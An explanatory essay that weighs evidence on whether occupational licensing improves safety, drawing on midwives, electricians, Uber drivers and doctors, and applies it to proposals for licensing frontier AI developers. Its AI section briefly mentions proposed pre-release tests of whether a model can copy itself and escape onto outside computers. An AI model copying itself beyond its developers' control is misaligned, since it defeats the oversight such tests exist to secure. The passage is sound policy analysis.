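# Does licensing improve safety, and what does that imply for licensing frontier AI developers?

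## What is a license, and how could it make anything safer?

A license is government permission to do something that is illegal without it. The government can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Governments license people, such as doctors, electricians and drivers, and organizations that run reactors, banks and day care centers. The usual justification is that the public is safer, or at least better served, when the state decides who may do the work. Economists have long doubted this. By 1990, more than 800 occupations needed a license in at least one American state. That year, Cox and Foster reviewed the evidence on licensing for the US Federal Trade Commission. They concluded that a well-designed license can protect health and safety, but that licensing frequently raises prices and many of the restrictions did not appear to improve quality.

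Since 2023 the dispute has extended to artificial intelligence. Senators, researchers and some company heads have proposed requiring licenses for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Whether this would improve safety depends partly on what is unique to AI, and in good part on older questions about what a license consists of and what happens to people who are refused one.

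### Registration, certification and licensing

Registration requires people to give the government their name and details, but not to pass a test. For example, someone opening a corner shop registers by filing its name and address with the state.

Certification is a credential that providers earn by passing a test but don't legally need in order to work. A car mechanic can take an exam to become certified, for example, but a mechanic who never took it can still repair brakes. A license is a legal requirement, so an American barber who cuts hair for money without one generally breaks state law.

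An organization can also hold a license for a site or an operation, called a facility license. A day care center needs one, and the state typically checks the building, the number of staff per child and the person in charge. Product approval is permission to sell or release one product, such as a new medicine, after a regulator has reviewed evidence about it. A hospital patient who takes a new heart drug relies on the doctor's license, the hospital's facility license and the drug's approval.

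People use these words loosely, but the arrangements give governments different powers. Registration gives a government information but no veto, and certification informs customers but leaves the choice to them. Only the other arrangements let a government stop an activity before it starts.

### The parts of a license

A driving license shows the parts of a licensing system. The trigger is the act that requires a license, here driving on a public road. The entry test consists of an eyesight check, a written test and a drive with an examiner. Conditions are rules the holder must then follow, such as wearing glasses while driving. Monitoring is how the state checks whether drivers follow the rules, using patrols and speed cameras. The holder must renew the license every few years, and the state can withdraw it, for example after a conviction for drunk driving.

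Some licenses demand a lot of people entering a profession and little of them afterward. American medicine was an example when *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny 1997) surveyed the economics of licensing. A doctor had to complete an approved course and pass an exam, but no law stopped an eye specialist from performing heart surgery. Critics complained that most disciplinary cases concerned improper prescribing or doctors' own use of drink and drugs, and few concerned competence. The exam also could not screen out people who would cheat their patients.

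So a study that finds fewer injuries under a license doesn't show which part of the license reduced them. This matters for policy because a government can use several of the parts on their own. It can inspect restaurant kitchens without examining every cook, and it can fine a builder who has never held a license.

### Two reasons to license

Economists usually begin with buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars. Suppose the quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, the owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than the price, whatever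 the price is, so no cars are sold. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that reduce this uncertainty.

A minimum standard can restore trade in Akerlof's market. If an inspector bars the sale of every car with quality below 2/3, all the remaining owners will sell at a price of 2. The average quality of their cars is 4/3, and a buyer values a car of that quality at 2. If the buyers have the money, two thirds of all the cars are sold, whereas none were sold without the standard.

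In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland generalized this idea and showed that a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not usually the best possible remedy. In the medical version, patients who cannot tell good doctors from bad ones pay them all the same fee, so the ablest people go into other work. A standard excludes the least able and raises the fee, which draws some of the ablest back. Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, as Svorny describes it, concerns effort instead. Training makes good work easier, so doctors who have had to train do good work more often.

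But neither model requires a license. In the car example, the inspector could stamp the better cars and leave owners free to offer the rest, and the stamped cars would sell just as well. Leland preferred certification as a less intrusive way to get the same improvement, and Shapiro also said it would produce the same results. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that quality deteriorates in such markets but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. Buyers' ignorance is a decent argument for giving them more information, but a much weaker one for forbidding them to buy.

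The argument from third parties is different, and here certification fails. A householder may know perfectly well that a cheap electrician is careless and hire him anyway, because part of the risk of fire falls on the people next door. A patient may accept poor treatment for an infection that others will then catch. The customer can ignore a certificate, and the neighbors have no say in the deal. If anything justifies making a credential compulsory, it is harm of this kind. (Governments also license in order to protect people from their own bad choices, which is a separate and more paternalistic reason.)

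Svorny also argues that the threat of losing a license can deter carelessness when a fine would not. A fine deters only up to the amount that the offender can pay, and people can hide assets or go bankrupt. A doctor who loses a license loses the return on years of training and, because licensing keeps rivals out, earnings above what other work would pay. On this account, the high earnings that critics object to help keep the doctor careful. Certification could not do the same, because competition from uncertified rivals would remove the extra earnings. The argument's force depends on whether anyone else monitors doctors, and Svorny grants that the case for medical licensing weakened once American courts made hospitals liable for their doctors and hospitals began to check on them seriously.

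### How a license can fail

The simplest way licensing can fail is by testing for something that has little to do with the harm. If haste and fatigue cause the injuries, an exam on theory will exclude some applicants but prevent few injuries.

Substitution is less obvious. This is the move of customers or producers to unlicensed alternatives when licensing makes the licensed ones scarcer or dearer. Suppose that unregulated providers cause 10 injuries per 10,000 jobs. A license cuts the rate to 8. It also raises the price, and 10% of customers respond by doing the job themselves or by hiring someone off the books, at a rate of 30 injuries per 10,000 jobs. The overall rate is then

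0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.2.

Licensed providers have become a fifth safer, but the public is slightly worse off. At these rates, the license has no net effect on injuries when one customer in eleven leaves, because the injury rate falls by 2 for jobs that stay with licensed providers and rises by 20 for jobs that go elsewhere. If the rate among the alternatives were only 15, the license would reduce injuries until two customers in seven had left. A researcher who counts injuries only among licensed providers' customers will report a success whether or not the public is safer. Svorny argues that expensive electricians may lead people to do their own wiring, which may cause more of the fires that the license was supposed to prevent.

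Weaker competition can also reduce the safety gain, because providers with fewer rivals have less reason to take care with their customers. And when the law requires everyone to take the same training, better methods are harder to introduce.

Another concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls or strongly influences its regulator. Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. One reason is that established practitioners are often exempt when the requirements go up, so newcomers bear the cost while those already in the profession earn more. A July 2026 summary of the field on the blog Conversable Economist describes the politics with an old phrase from the study of regulation, "Baptists and bootleggers". Both groups supported limits on the legal sale of alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the limits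 were good for business. With licensing, people who want to prevent a repeat of some real injury end up allied with practitioners who want fewer competitors.

The extent of capture is harder to establish. In 1958 Reuben Kessel accused the American Medical Association of using its control over the accreditation of medical schools to hold down the number of doctors. But Svorny cites two later studies that found enrollment rose and fell with demand from applicants and donors, as one would expect without a cartel. An industry's support for a license is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the license works.

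### How researchers isolate the effect

Comparing places that require a license with places that don't is misleading. Rich communities may pass stricter rules because they want better services, and may also pay more and have fewer accidents for reasons unrelated to the rules. Comparing one place before and after it introduces a license is no better if tools, materials or other safety laws changed in the same years.

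Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It compares the change in a place that introduced a rule with the change over the same period in a place that did not. Suppose injuries fall from 12 to 8 in a state that starts licensing, and from 11 to 9 in a neighboring state that does not. Injuries fell by 4 in the first state, but a fall of 2 would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the license is a reduction of 2. This estimate depends on the assumption that injuries in the two states would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Researchers check this by looking at whether the trends were parallel in the years before the law. The method is well suited to laws that take effect in different states in different years, as the American midwifery laws of the early twentieth century did.

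A border comparison uses only neighboring counties on either side of a state line, where incomes, weather and buildings are similar. But people cross borders, which weakens the comparison. If careless electricians turned away by one state set up in the next, the licensed side looks better partly because the other side has become worse.

Researchers can test the effect of a license by checking whether harm rises after a state abolishes it or drops one of its requirements. Studies that end too soon may miss an increase, because people who trained under the old rule keep working for years, and a lapse in standards may take a long time to show.

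No study design can make up for poor measurement. Serious injuries are rare, so many studies measure safety indirectly, through complaints, ratings or insurance premiums, which may be only weakly related to actual harm. As of 1997, Svorny knew of no study that had tried to calculate the gain from a license after subtracting its costs.

Introducing a license is a different change from tightening an existing one. A first license may exclude people with no training, and it also creates a register, inspectors and the power to withdraw the license. Adding 200 hours to a course that everyone already takes changes only the entry requirement, and most of the people it affects were already competent. A finding that extra hours have no effect is therefore weak evidence against having a license at all, and a gain from introducing a license is no argument for making it ever stricter.

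Much of the older research measured how strict licensing was, often by the exam pass rate, which also depends on who chooses to take the exam. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks, Karch and colleagues have since assembled data from 1870 to 2020 that separate the first licensing law for each of several hundred occupations from later changes in its requirements. In theory, the first law need not be the valuable step. In the model of *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, introducing a minimum standard where none existed lowers overall welfare because it shrinks the supply of skill.

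### The proposal to license AI

For AI in 2023, the question was of the first kind, whether to introduce a license where none existed. On May 16, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new government agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a license. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His answer included most of the parts of a license, with a trigger, an entry test, monitoring and withdrawal.

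Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, and not for the models of the day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted something closer to product approval, with a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency able to recall systems already released. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on its riskiest uses.

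Other support came quickly. *Support for Licensing* (2023), a collection of statements published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes Microsoft endorsing a licensing regime run by a new regulator. It also quotes OpenAI asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", though only licensing would give the government the power to refuse a developer permission.

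Altman did not hold the position for long. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). He later asked Congress to pay for government testing of models without requiring government approval (The Next Web, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had meanwhile outlined a licensing law, which Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) dates to September 7, 2023. The one-page text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To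 be licensed, they would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included expressly to prevent capture. The page does not specify how good a company's testing must be or what result would lead to a refusal. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted.

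Twenty-four researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote the fullest early treatment of licensing for frontier AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They based their case on severe risks to public safety, which is a form of the argument from third parties. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other regulation looks inadequate, and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also distinguished two points at which a government could require permission.

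A company would need a deployment license before it widely released a new frontier model, and would get one by showing that it had met a set of safety standards. Medicines are licensed this way. A development license would be required before the company built the model. It might require the company to secure its models against theft and to assess the risks of a training run before starting it. Requiring permission at that stage is rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, screen their staff and admit inspectors.

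They consider the earlier point because a model can do harm before its release. Someone may steal it, or the company may use it internally and never release it. If only deployment required a license, a company could use a model internally without asking anyone.

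## Does licensing workers make their work safer or better?

Most of what economists know about licensing and safety comes from studies of occupations. Governments have licensed hundreds of occupations at different dates and on different terms, so researchers can compare the results. Surveys of this research mostly report that licensing, or stricter licensing, made no measurable difference to quality. The best-documented exception concerns deaths in childbirth.

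### What the surveys count

The newest survey is Janna Johnson's "Occupational Licensing in the United States", in the Winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. On the blog Conversable Economist, the journal's managing editor recommends it as a starting point. Miron (2026), an opponent of licensing, cites it in *Freeing Workers to Work*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, for the statement that existing evidence does not support the standard argument that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. A lack of supporting evidence is weaker than evidence that licensing fails, but many people who argue about licensing confuse the two.

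A 2015 White House report on licensing has also been overstated. White House staff reviewed twelve studies, in fields that included teaching, dentistry and floristry, and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in two of them. The John Locke Foundation, a group critical of licensing, quotes the report as finding no "large improvements in quality or health and safety" from more stringent licensing. The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015) presented this as a finding that licensing does not improve public health and safety. But the quoted finding is about making licenses stricter, and it does not rule out small improvements. According to the report, the benefits of licensing are clearest where customers' health is at risk or where they have trouble telling good providers from bad.

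Many studies examine the effects of stricter licensing because requirements differ so much between states. Some states require eleven days of training for a security guard's license, while others require up to three years. Brookings (2015), a policy brief by the economist Morris Kleiner, describes studies that use these differences and concludes that they provide little evidence that stricter licensing improves services. These findings are more relevant to whether a state should lengthen required training than to whether it should require a license at all.

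The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies and classifies the relationship between licensing and quality as positive in 5, negative in 3, absent in 12 and mixed in 9. The Institute is a law firm that campaigns against occupational licensing and sues to overturn licensing rules, so it has a stake in the count. Its list covers the same three fields as the White House's dozen and probably overlaps with it, so the two counts don't amount to 41 separate pieces of evidence.

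Few of the 29 studies are about safety. Eight are about teachers, mostly judged by their students' test scores, five are about real estate agents, and three are about accountants. One study of a law intended to improve airline pilots' safety and performance measured flight delays. Two of the "no effect" results come from the Institute for Justice's own studies, one using a contest in which judges scored florists' work and the other comparing tour guides' online ratings. Only four studies use death rates, and none counts injuries. Of those four, one found that licensing midwives saved lives (discussed below), two found no effect, and one had mixed results. The Institute's *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* acknowledges that research on health, safety and quality is "comparatively sparse", but says most of it suggests licensing does little for any of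 them.

Another weakness of counting studies this way is that it can't distinguish between two meanings of "no effect." The phrase can mean that a researcher measured the effect precisely and found it close to zero, or that the data were too thin to detect an effect of any plausible size.

### Studies that find no gain

The most ambitious recent study is *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). Uber's software generally sends the nearest driver, so passengers don't choose between licensed and unlicensed drivers, and neither group of drivers can pick the easier passengers. This let the researchers compare the two groups using passengers' ratings and telematics data, which record how sharply a car brakes and accelerates. They studied drivers on the border between New York City and New Jersey and in Houston, where the licensing rule ended in 2017. They found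 no consistent evidence that licensing improved either outcome. In Houston, drivers who entered after the rule ended were indistinguishable on these measures from those who had held a license, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

An earlier version of the study appeared in Jason Hicks's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the dissertation, a New York license initially cost at least $2,000 and required a defensive driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, a 24-hour course for hired drivers and a fingerprint check. New Jersey required no license but let New York drivers pick up passengers there. The sample included 481,474 New Jersey trips by drivers with New York licenses and 983,114 by unlicensed drivers between July 2016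 and July 2017. Hicks compared trips where the nearest driver was licensed and the second nearest was not with trips where the order was reversed. The licensed drivers received lower ratings but braked hard less often.

The pattern was reversed in Houston, where previously licensed drivers received higher ratings but braked hard more often, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's companion review of about 164,000 trips. If the licenses had worked as intended, we would expect licensed drivers to do better on safety in both places.

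The department rated the dissertation's causal evidence as low because drivers were not randomly assigned licenses, a limitation the final paper shares. Uber's software assigned trips to drivers more or less at random, but a New York driver may brake differently because of the course or because of years spent in Manhattan traffic. Uber also supplied the data, and Jonathan Hall, one of the researchers, was an Uber employee when an early draft of *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* circulated. That draft, which covered Seattle instead of Houston, also found that licensing had little influence on passengers' satisfaction or on measures of health and safety.

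Electricians should be a better test, because their mistakes can kill. In *Life, limbs, and licensing*, Kleiner and Park (2014) used confidential government records from 1992 to 2007, covering injuries in 39 states and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Over those years, the number of states with a state-level license rose from 38 to 45. Electric current killed more than half of the electricians who died at work, and training ought to prevent that kind of accident. About a tenth of the class time for a license covers health and safety.

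The study found that licensing requirements had no systematic effect on injuries, on how long injured electricians took to return to work, or on deaths. The individual results are odd. Each additional requirement was associated with about 1.1 more reported injuries per 100 electricians a year, perhaps because licensed firms keep better records. A practical exam was associated with 4.6 fewer injuries but more deaths. Only Alabama and Arizona had such an exam, and neither changed its requirements during the study period, so the exam results may reflect something else about those states.

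The study is less informative about deaths than the word "no" suggests. Compared with having no license, a state license changed the death rate by an estimated 0.05 per 10,000 electricians a year, with a standard error of 0.53. That estimate is consistent with either a reduction or an increase of one death per 10,000. The comparison also depends on few changes in the law. Four of the seven new state licenses replaced local ones, so only Louisiana, Massachusetts and Tennessee went from no license to a state license, and Massachusetts did so in 2007, the last year of the data.

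The same researchers had written an earlier report on electricians and plumbers, *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (Kleiner and Park 2010), for a research center linked to the building unions. It also found little influence on deaths, but its most rigorous tests showed some reduction in injuries. The two versions give opposite results for compulsory continuing education, which shortened electricians' absences after an injury in the earlier version and lengthened them in the later one. Because the results change so easily, they are weak evidence for or against a safety benefit from licensing.

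Both versions measure harm to electricians, but the usual argument for licensing them is that it protects customers and neighbors. These records would not include a house fire caused by bad wiring done ten years earlier.

Two further studies cover a wider range of work but rely on customers' opinions. Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson's 2020 working paper used customers' satisfaction and hiring decisions to study home-improvement workers such as painters and interior designers, and the Institute for Justice lists it as finding no effect. Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, matched licensing rules for 38 occupations to data on 15 million American businesses. Licensing requirements were not generally associated with higher consumer ratings, and in some cases were associated with lower ones. The study didn't measure the effect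 of a change in the law, and even a sample this large doesn't correct for other differences between the places compared. The Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organization, helped fund the study.

Dentistry is one of the few fields in which researchers have examined the customers themselves. A 2000 study by Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than recruits from states with looser rules. An earlier study of naval recruits also found little evidence of a benefit. Again, this is evidence about the strictness of licensing rather than licensing itself, because every recruit came from a state that licensed its dentists.

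Kleiner co-wrote much of this literature, including the studies of Uber drivers, electricians and dentists, and four of the 29 studies on the Institute's list. His results may well be right, but there are fewer independent research teams than papers.

### Midwives, 1900–1940

In the early twentieth century, about 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births. Around half died of puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands, clothes and instruments. Most women gave birth at home, where a single doctor or midwife was responsible for the outcome. Many midwives had no formal training.

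Doctors and public health officials blamed midwives for the fevers. But studies at the time found that doctors' patients died at higher rates than trained midwives' patients, because doctors used forceps freely and often came straight from people with infectious diseases. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others thought this impractical and proposed licensing and supervision instead. So the campaign for midwife licensing came largely from midwives' competitors, which is the kind of origin critics of licensing warn about, and it targeted women who were often Black or foreign-born and had little political influence.

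The laws nevertheless appear to have saved lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) gathered the dates and contents of the laws that 22 states introduced between 1900 and 1940. They matched these to annual death counts from the Census Bureau, giving 1,296 observations, each for one state in one year. For 18 of the states, they had counts from both before and after the law. They estimated the laws' effect by difference-in-differences.

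In the simplest version of the analysis, licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7.3%. The researchers then adjusted for each state's age and racial makeup, urban share, number of doctors, rules for licensing doctors, whether women could vote, and federal spending on maternal care. They also adjusted for deaths from typhoid and from a form of tuberculosis spread through milk, as indicators of water and milk quality. With these adjustments and separate time trends for each state, the estimate stayed between 7% and 8%. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12% for the version with the most controls. A 2016 working paper by the same team, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, had put the reduction at 6–7%.

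Maternal deaths did not begin to fall faster before the licensing laws took effect, as they probably would have if states had introduced licenses while also improving hygiene generally. Anderson and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where a midwife's license could not have had one. Licensing had no clear relationship with deaths from malaria or influenza. In one version of the test, deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs were slightly higher after the laws, which is the wrong direction to explain a fall in maternal deaths. The most telling tests concern tetanus and bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, because cleaner medical practice would have reduced both. They found no significant change in either.

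The requirements varied widely. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants by their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required graduation from a recognized school and an exam. New York City, among the strictest, required midwives to attend at least 20 deliveries under a doctor's supervision and to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times. Many of the rules were prohibitions. Several states prohibited midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and three banned internal examinations. An author who described the training in South Carolina in 1920 wrote that it consisted "principally of what not to do", plus simple rules of cleanliness.

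Anderson and colleagues divided the 18 states into three groups. Maternal deaths fell by about 5% in the eight states where a midwife could get a license after basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer, and by about the same in the five that required an exam but not a diploma. They fell by about 13% in the five that generally required graduation from a midwifery school. These groups are small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, even a license that required only basic instruction seems to have reduced deaths, and there is no sign that requiring an exam reduced them further.

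Other patterns in the data fit the idea that the licenses caused the fall. The fall was concentrated in states with relatively large Black populations, where more women used midwives. It was about 9% in towns and cities, where enforcement was stricter, and a statistically insignificant 4% in rural areas. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8%, as expected if midwives were washing their hands. Deaths from other causes fell by about 7%, which is harder to explain by hand washing. The researchers suggest that licensed midwives recognized complications and sent for a doctor in time.

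The estimate may be too high, at least for the later years, because it covers all births, including those that doctors attended. Before the First World War, midwives attended about 40% of births, so a 7.3% reduction in total deaths implies an 18% reduction among midwives' patients, if the laws didn't change that share and reduced deaths only among those patients. By 1935 the share had fallen to about 13%, so licensing would have had to prevent more than half of the deaths among midwives' patients to reduce total deaths by 7.3%. That would be a large effect for some instruction in hygiene, although a historical study credited trained midwives in Sweden with reducing deaths from causes other than infection by 46%.

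However, using all births makes the result more convincing in one important way. If the laws had driven some women to give birth with only a neighbor to help, the totals would include any resulting deaths. Hardly any of the studies with null results can account for this kind of substitution.

### Doctors, lawyers and nurses

The evidence on early doctors points in the same direction but is much weaker. In 2005, Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim asked whether stricter licensing of doctors had contributed to the large fall in American death rates in the early twentieth century. They gave each state one point for each of seven requirements it imposed, such as an exam, a four-year medical course and an internship. After adjusting for income, urbanization and the number of doctors, they found that states with more points had fewer maternal deaths. But Anderson and colleagues point out that the data on maternal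 deaths covered only two years, 1920 and 1930, which makes it hard to rule out other explanations.

Law and Kim put more weight on appendicitis, for which they had three years of data. They argued that appendicitis strikes more or less at random, so differences in who gets it are unlikely to distort the comparison. They again found fewer deaths where licensing was stricter. But survival also depended on access to surgery, and hospitals didn't spread evenly across the country. The Institute for Justice classifies the study as mixed and lists a 1984 study of doctors' licensing and death rates as finding no effect.

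Even so, the economist Edward Timmons, who is generally skeptical of licensing, says in Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* that a few studies of these early laws, covering doctors and midwives around 1900, found some benefits for consumers.

Kyle Rozema (2021) studied lawyers in states that had once let graduates of certain law schools practice without taking the bar exam, and then abolished the privilege. Lawyers admitted without the exam were publicly disciplined about as often as other lawyers during their first decade of practice. Modest differences emerged later, which a study covering only those ten years would have missed. Public discipline is an imperfect measure, because it records only the misconduct that somebody reports and a state bar punishes.

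Researchers have also studied what happens when states relax the rules for people who already hold a license. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can do some of a doctor's work, and only some states let them prescribe controlled drugs. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 no relationship between forbidding this and infant deaths. According to the Institute for Justice's list, the study also found no effect on malpractice lawsuits.

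Some states require certified nurse-midwives to practice under a doctor's supervision. In a 2017 study, Sara Markowitz and colleagues found that this requirement had no detectable effect on birth weight, the length of pregnancy or injuries to babies during birth, though it made cesarean sections more likely. These midwives already had extensive training, unlike those in the early twentieth century, when requiring a few lessons and a permit reduced deaths.

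### When does a license help?

This contrast may explain why the evidence is split. Four conditions favored the midwife laws. Nobody had regulated the work before. The harm was severe and, by modern standards, very common. One person was responsible for each birth. And doctors already knew how to prevent much of the harm, with measures simple enough for a county nurse to teach. If these are the conditions under which licensing helps, most modern licenses should help less, since they typically meet only one or two.

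The table gives a rough judgment of how some of the main cases compare.

| Work licensed | Unregulated before? | Severe harm? | One person responsible? | Known remedy taught? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Yes | Yes, common | Yes | Yes | Maternal deaths fell 7–8% |
| Doctors, early 1900s | Mostly not | Yes, common | Often | Partly | Some death rates lower, thin data |
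| Electricians, 1992–2007 | Mostly not | Yes, rare | Not always | Yes | No clear effect, wide uncertainty |
| Uber drivers, 2016–2017 | No | Yes, rare | Mostly | Partly | No consistent effect |
| Modern nurse-midwives (doctor's supervision) | No | Yes, rare | No | No | No effect on babies' health |

The first condition needs care because other safeguards can provide the same protection as a license. An Uber driver without a special license still has an ordinary driving license, and passengers rate every trip. Federal safety rules introduced in the 1990s required electricians to do less work on live circuits, whether or not their state licensed them. In such cases, a null result shows that the license added little to existing protections, but not what would happen if the license were the only protection.

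Doctors don't fit the explanation well. Most states already licensed them by 1900, so Law and Kim were largely measuring the effect of stricter requirements, and they still found lower death rates. Either the finding is unreliable, which is possible with so few years of data, or stricter requirements can also help when the existing standard is very low.

Real estate agents fit the four conditions even less well. Three of the five positive results on the Institute for Justice's list concern them, and the harm in their case is financial. But the list's other two studies of them found no effect, and all five studies of agents rely on complaints or disciplinary actions. A rule that leads agents to keep better paperwork might reduce complaints without much improving how well they serve clients. The four conditions are probably not necessary for every kind of improvement in quality, and they may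 matter more for safety.

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, suggests that the evidence may also be mixed because licenses have different requirements. Education and experience usually provide some evidence of a worker's skill, but the ability to pay a fee provides very little. A license that mainly requires a fee would then do little for safety, even in a dangerous, unregulated occupation. This is compatible with the midwife results, since instruction in hygiene directly addressed the main cause of death.

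The bigger difficulty is that the explanation has four conditions and only one well-measured success to support them. Other features of early midwifery could explain that success just as well. The patients were often poor, there were no antibiotics for most of the period, and in several states the license came with free teaching from a public employee. Perhaps the teaching did all the good and the license only gave midwives a reason to attend. North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands years before it required them to hold a license. In rural Norway between 1887 and 1921, a 10% increase in the number of trained midwives, which did not involve a licensing law, was associated with a 13% fall in maternal deaths.

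Licenses may also prevent more serious harm than the modern studies can detect. Suppose that one unlicensed Uber trip in 200,000 ends in a serious crash and that a license halves the risk. The New Jersey trips that Hicks studied would then be expected to include about five serious crashes with unlicensed drivers and about one with licensed drivers. If the license did nothing, the expected numbers would be about five and two. That difference is too small to detect, even with almost 1.5 million trips. Researchers therefore use hard braking, which happens often enough to measure but may be only loosely related to crashes.

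Customer ratings are a worse measure of safety. A passenger can't see a worn brake pad, and a homeowner can't see a bad electrical connection behind the wall, so they rate what they can judge, such as whether the car was clean, the driver polite or the paint even. They have no reason to give a lower rating for a danger that has not yet caused harm. The people harmed most may be unable to leave a rating, or may never have been customers.

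A study based on ratings would probably have missed the benefit of the midwife laws. A 7.3% reduction from the study's average of 648 deaths per 100,000 births means one fewer death in about 2,100 births, which would hardly have changed the average rating given by surviving mothers. The ratings studies are therefore decent evidence that licensing does little for ordinary service, but they are nearly useless for judging whether it prevents rare disasters.

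Poorer countries could provide a better test of the four conditions. In many of them, attendants with no formal training still deliver most babies. When the midwife study appeared, estimates of maternal deaths in sub-Saharan Africa ranged from 380 to 730 per 100,000 live births, close to the American rate a century earlier. If a government there introduced licensing in different districts at different dates, researchers could compare the districts much as Anderson and colleagues compared American states. They could also offer the same training in some districts without requiring a license, which would show whether the legal requirement adds anything to the training.

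## Whom does licensing keep out, and would an AI license entrench the largest firms?

The evidence that licensing raises pay and keeps people out of occupations is more consistent than the evidence on safety. Critics of AI licensing cite the evidence on pay and entry when they warn that a license would protect the few companies already at the frontier. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on how a license excludes people and who writes and enforces the rules.

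### Pay, jobs and who bears the cost

The fullest estimate of the costs comes from Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. They used differences in which occupations states license. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin doesn't. Since 2015 the US government's monthly labor survey has asked workers whether they hold a license. Kleiner and Soltas used the answers to test whether pay and employment were also unusual where the share of licensed workers was unusually high for that occupation and state. They estimate that licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raises average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts the number of workers by 29%.

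They then inferred who gains and loses. If fewer people choose an occupation even though it pays more, the extra pay must be too little to make up for the cost of entering it. If customers can easily switch to other services and their total spending on this one falls, any improvement in quality must be worth less to them than the rise in price. On this reasoning, licensing destroys about 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the total benefit workers and customers get from trading. Workers bear about 70% of the loss and customers 30%.

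Most licensing laws exempt at least some people already in the occupation, a practice called grandfathering. The loss from licensing falls on people who enter later, whose higher wages cover only about 60% of what their training costs. This may explain why workers often lobby for licensing rules even though workers lose most from them.

The estimate has two limits. First, it covers only occupations that some states license and others don't, so it is weak evidence about doctors or lawyers. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to occupations that every state licenses, they found that customers valued the licensed service enough to make licensing a net benefit. Second, they assumed that nobody outside the transaction is harmed, so the estimate leaves out harms such as a fire that spreads to a neighbor's house. The 12% is better read as a loss that protection for third parties would have to outweigh.

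*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, by Osborne Jackson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines which licensing requirements keep people out of an occupation. Jackson matched state rules compiled by the Institute for Justice to survey records of 12,004 workers in 54 low- and middle-earning occupations. The survey recorded each worker's occupation twice, 15 months apart. A licensing rule reduced the chance that a worker would enter an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, but had no significant effect on leaving. Fees, minimum schooling and minimum age drove the reduction in entry, but the number of exams did not, even though exams are the most direct test of competence among the four requirements.

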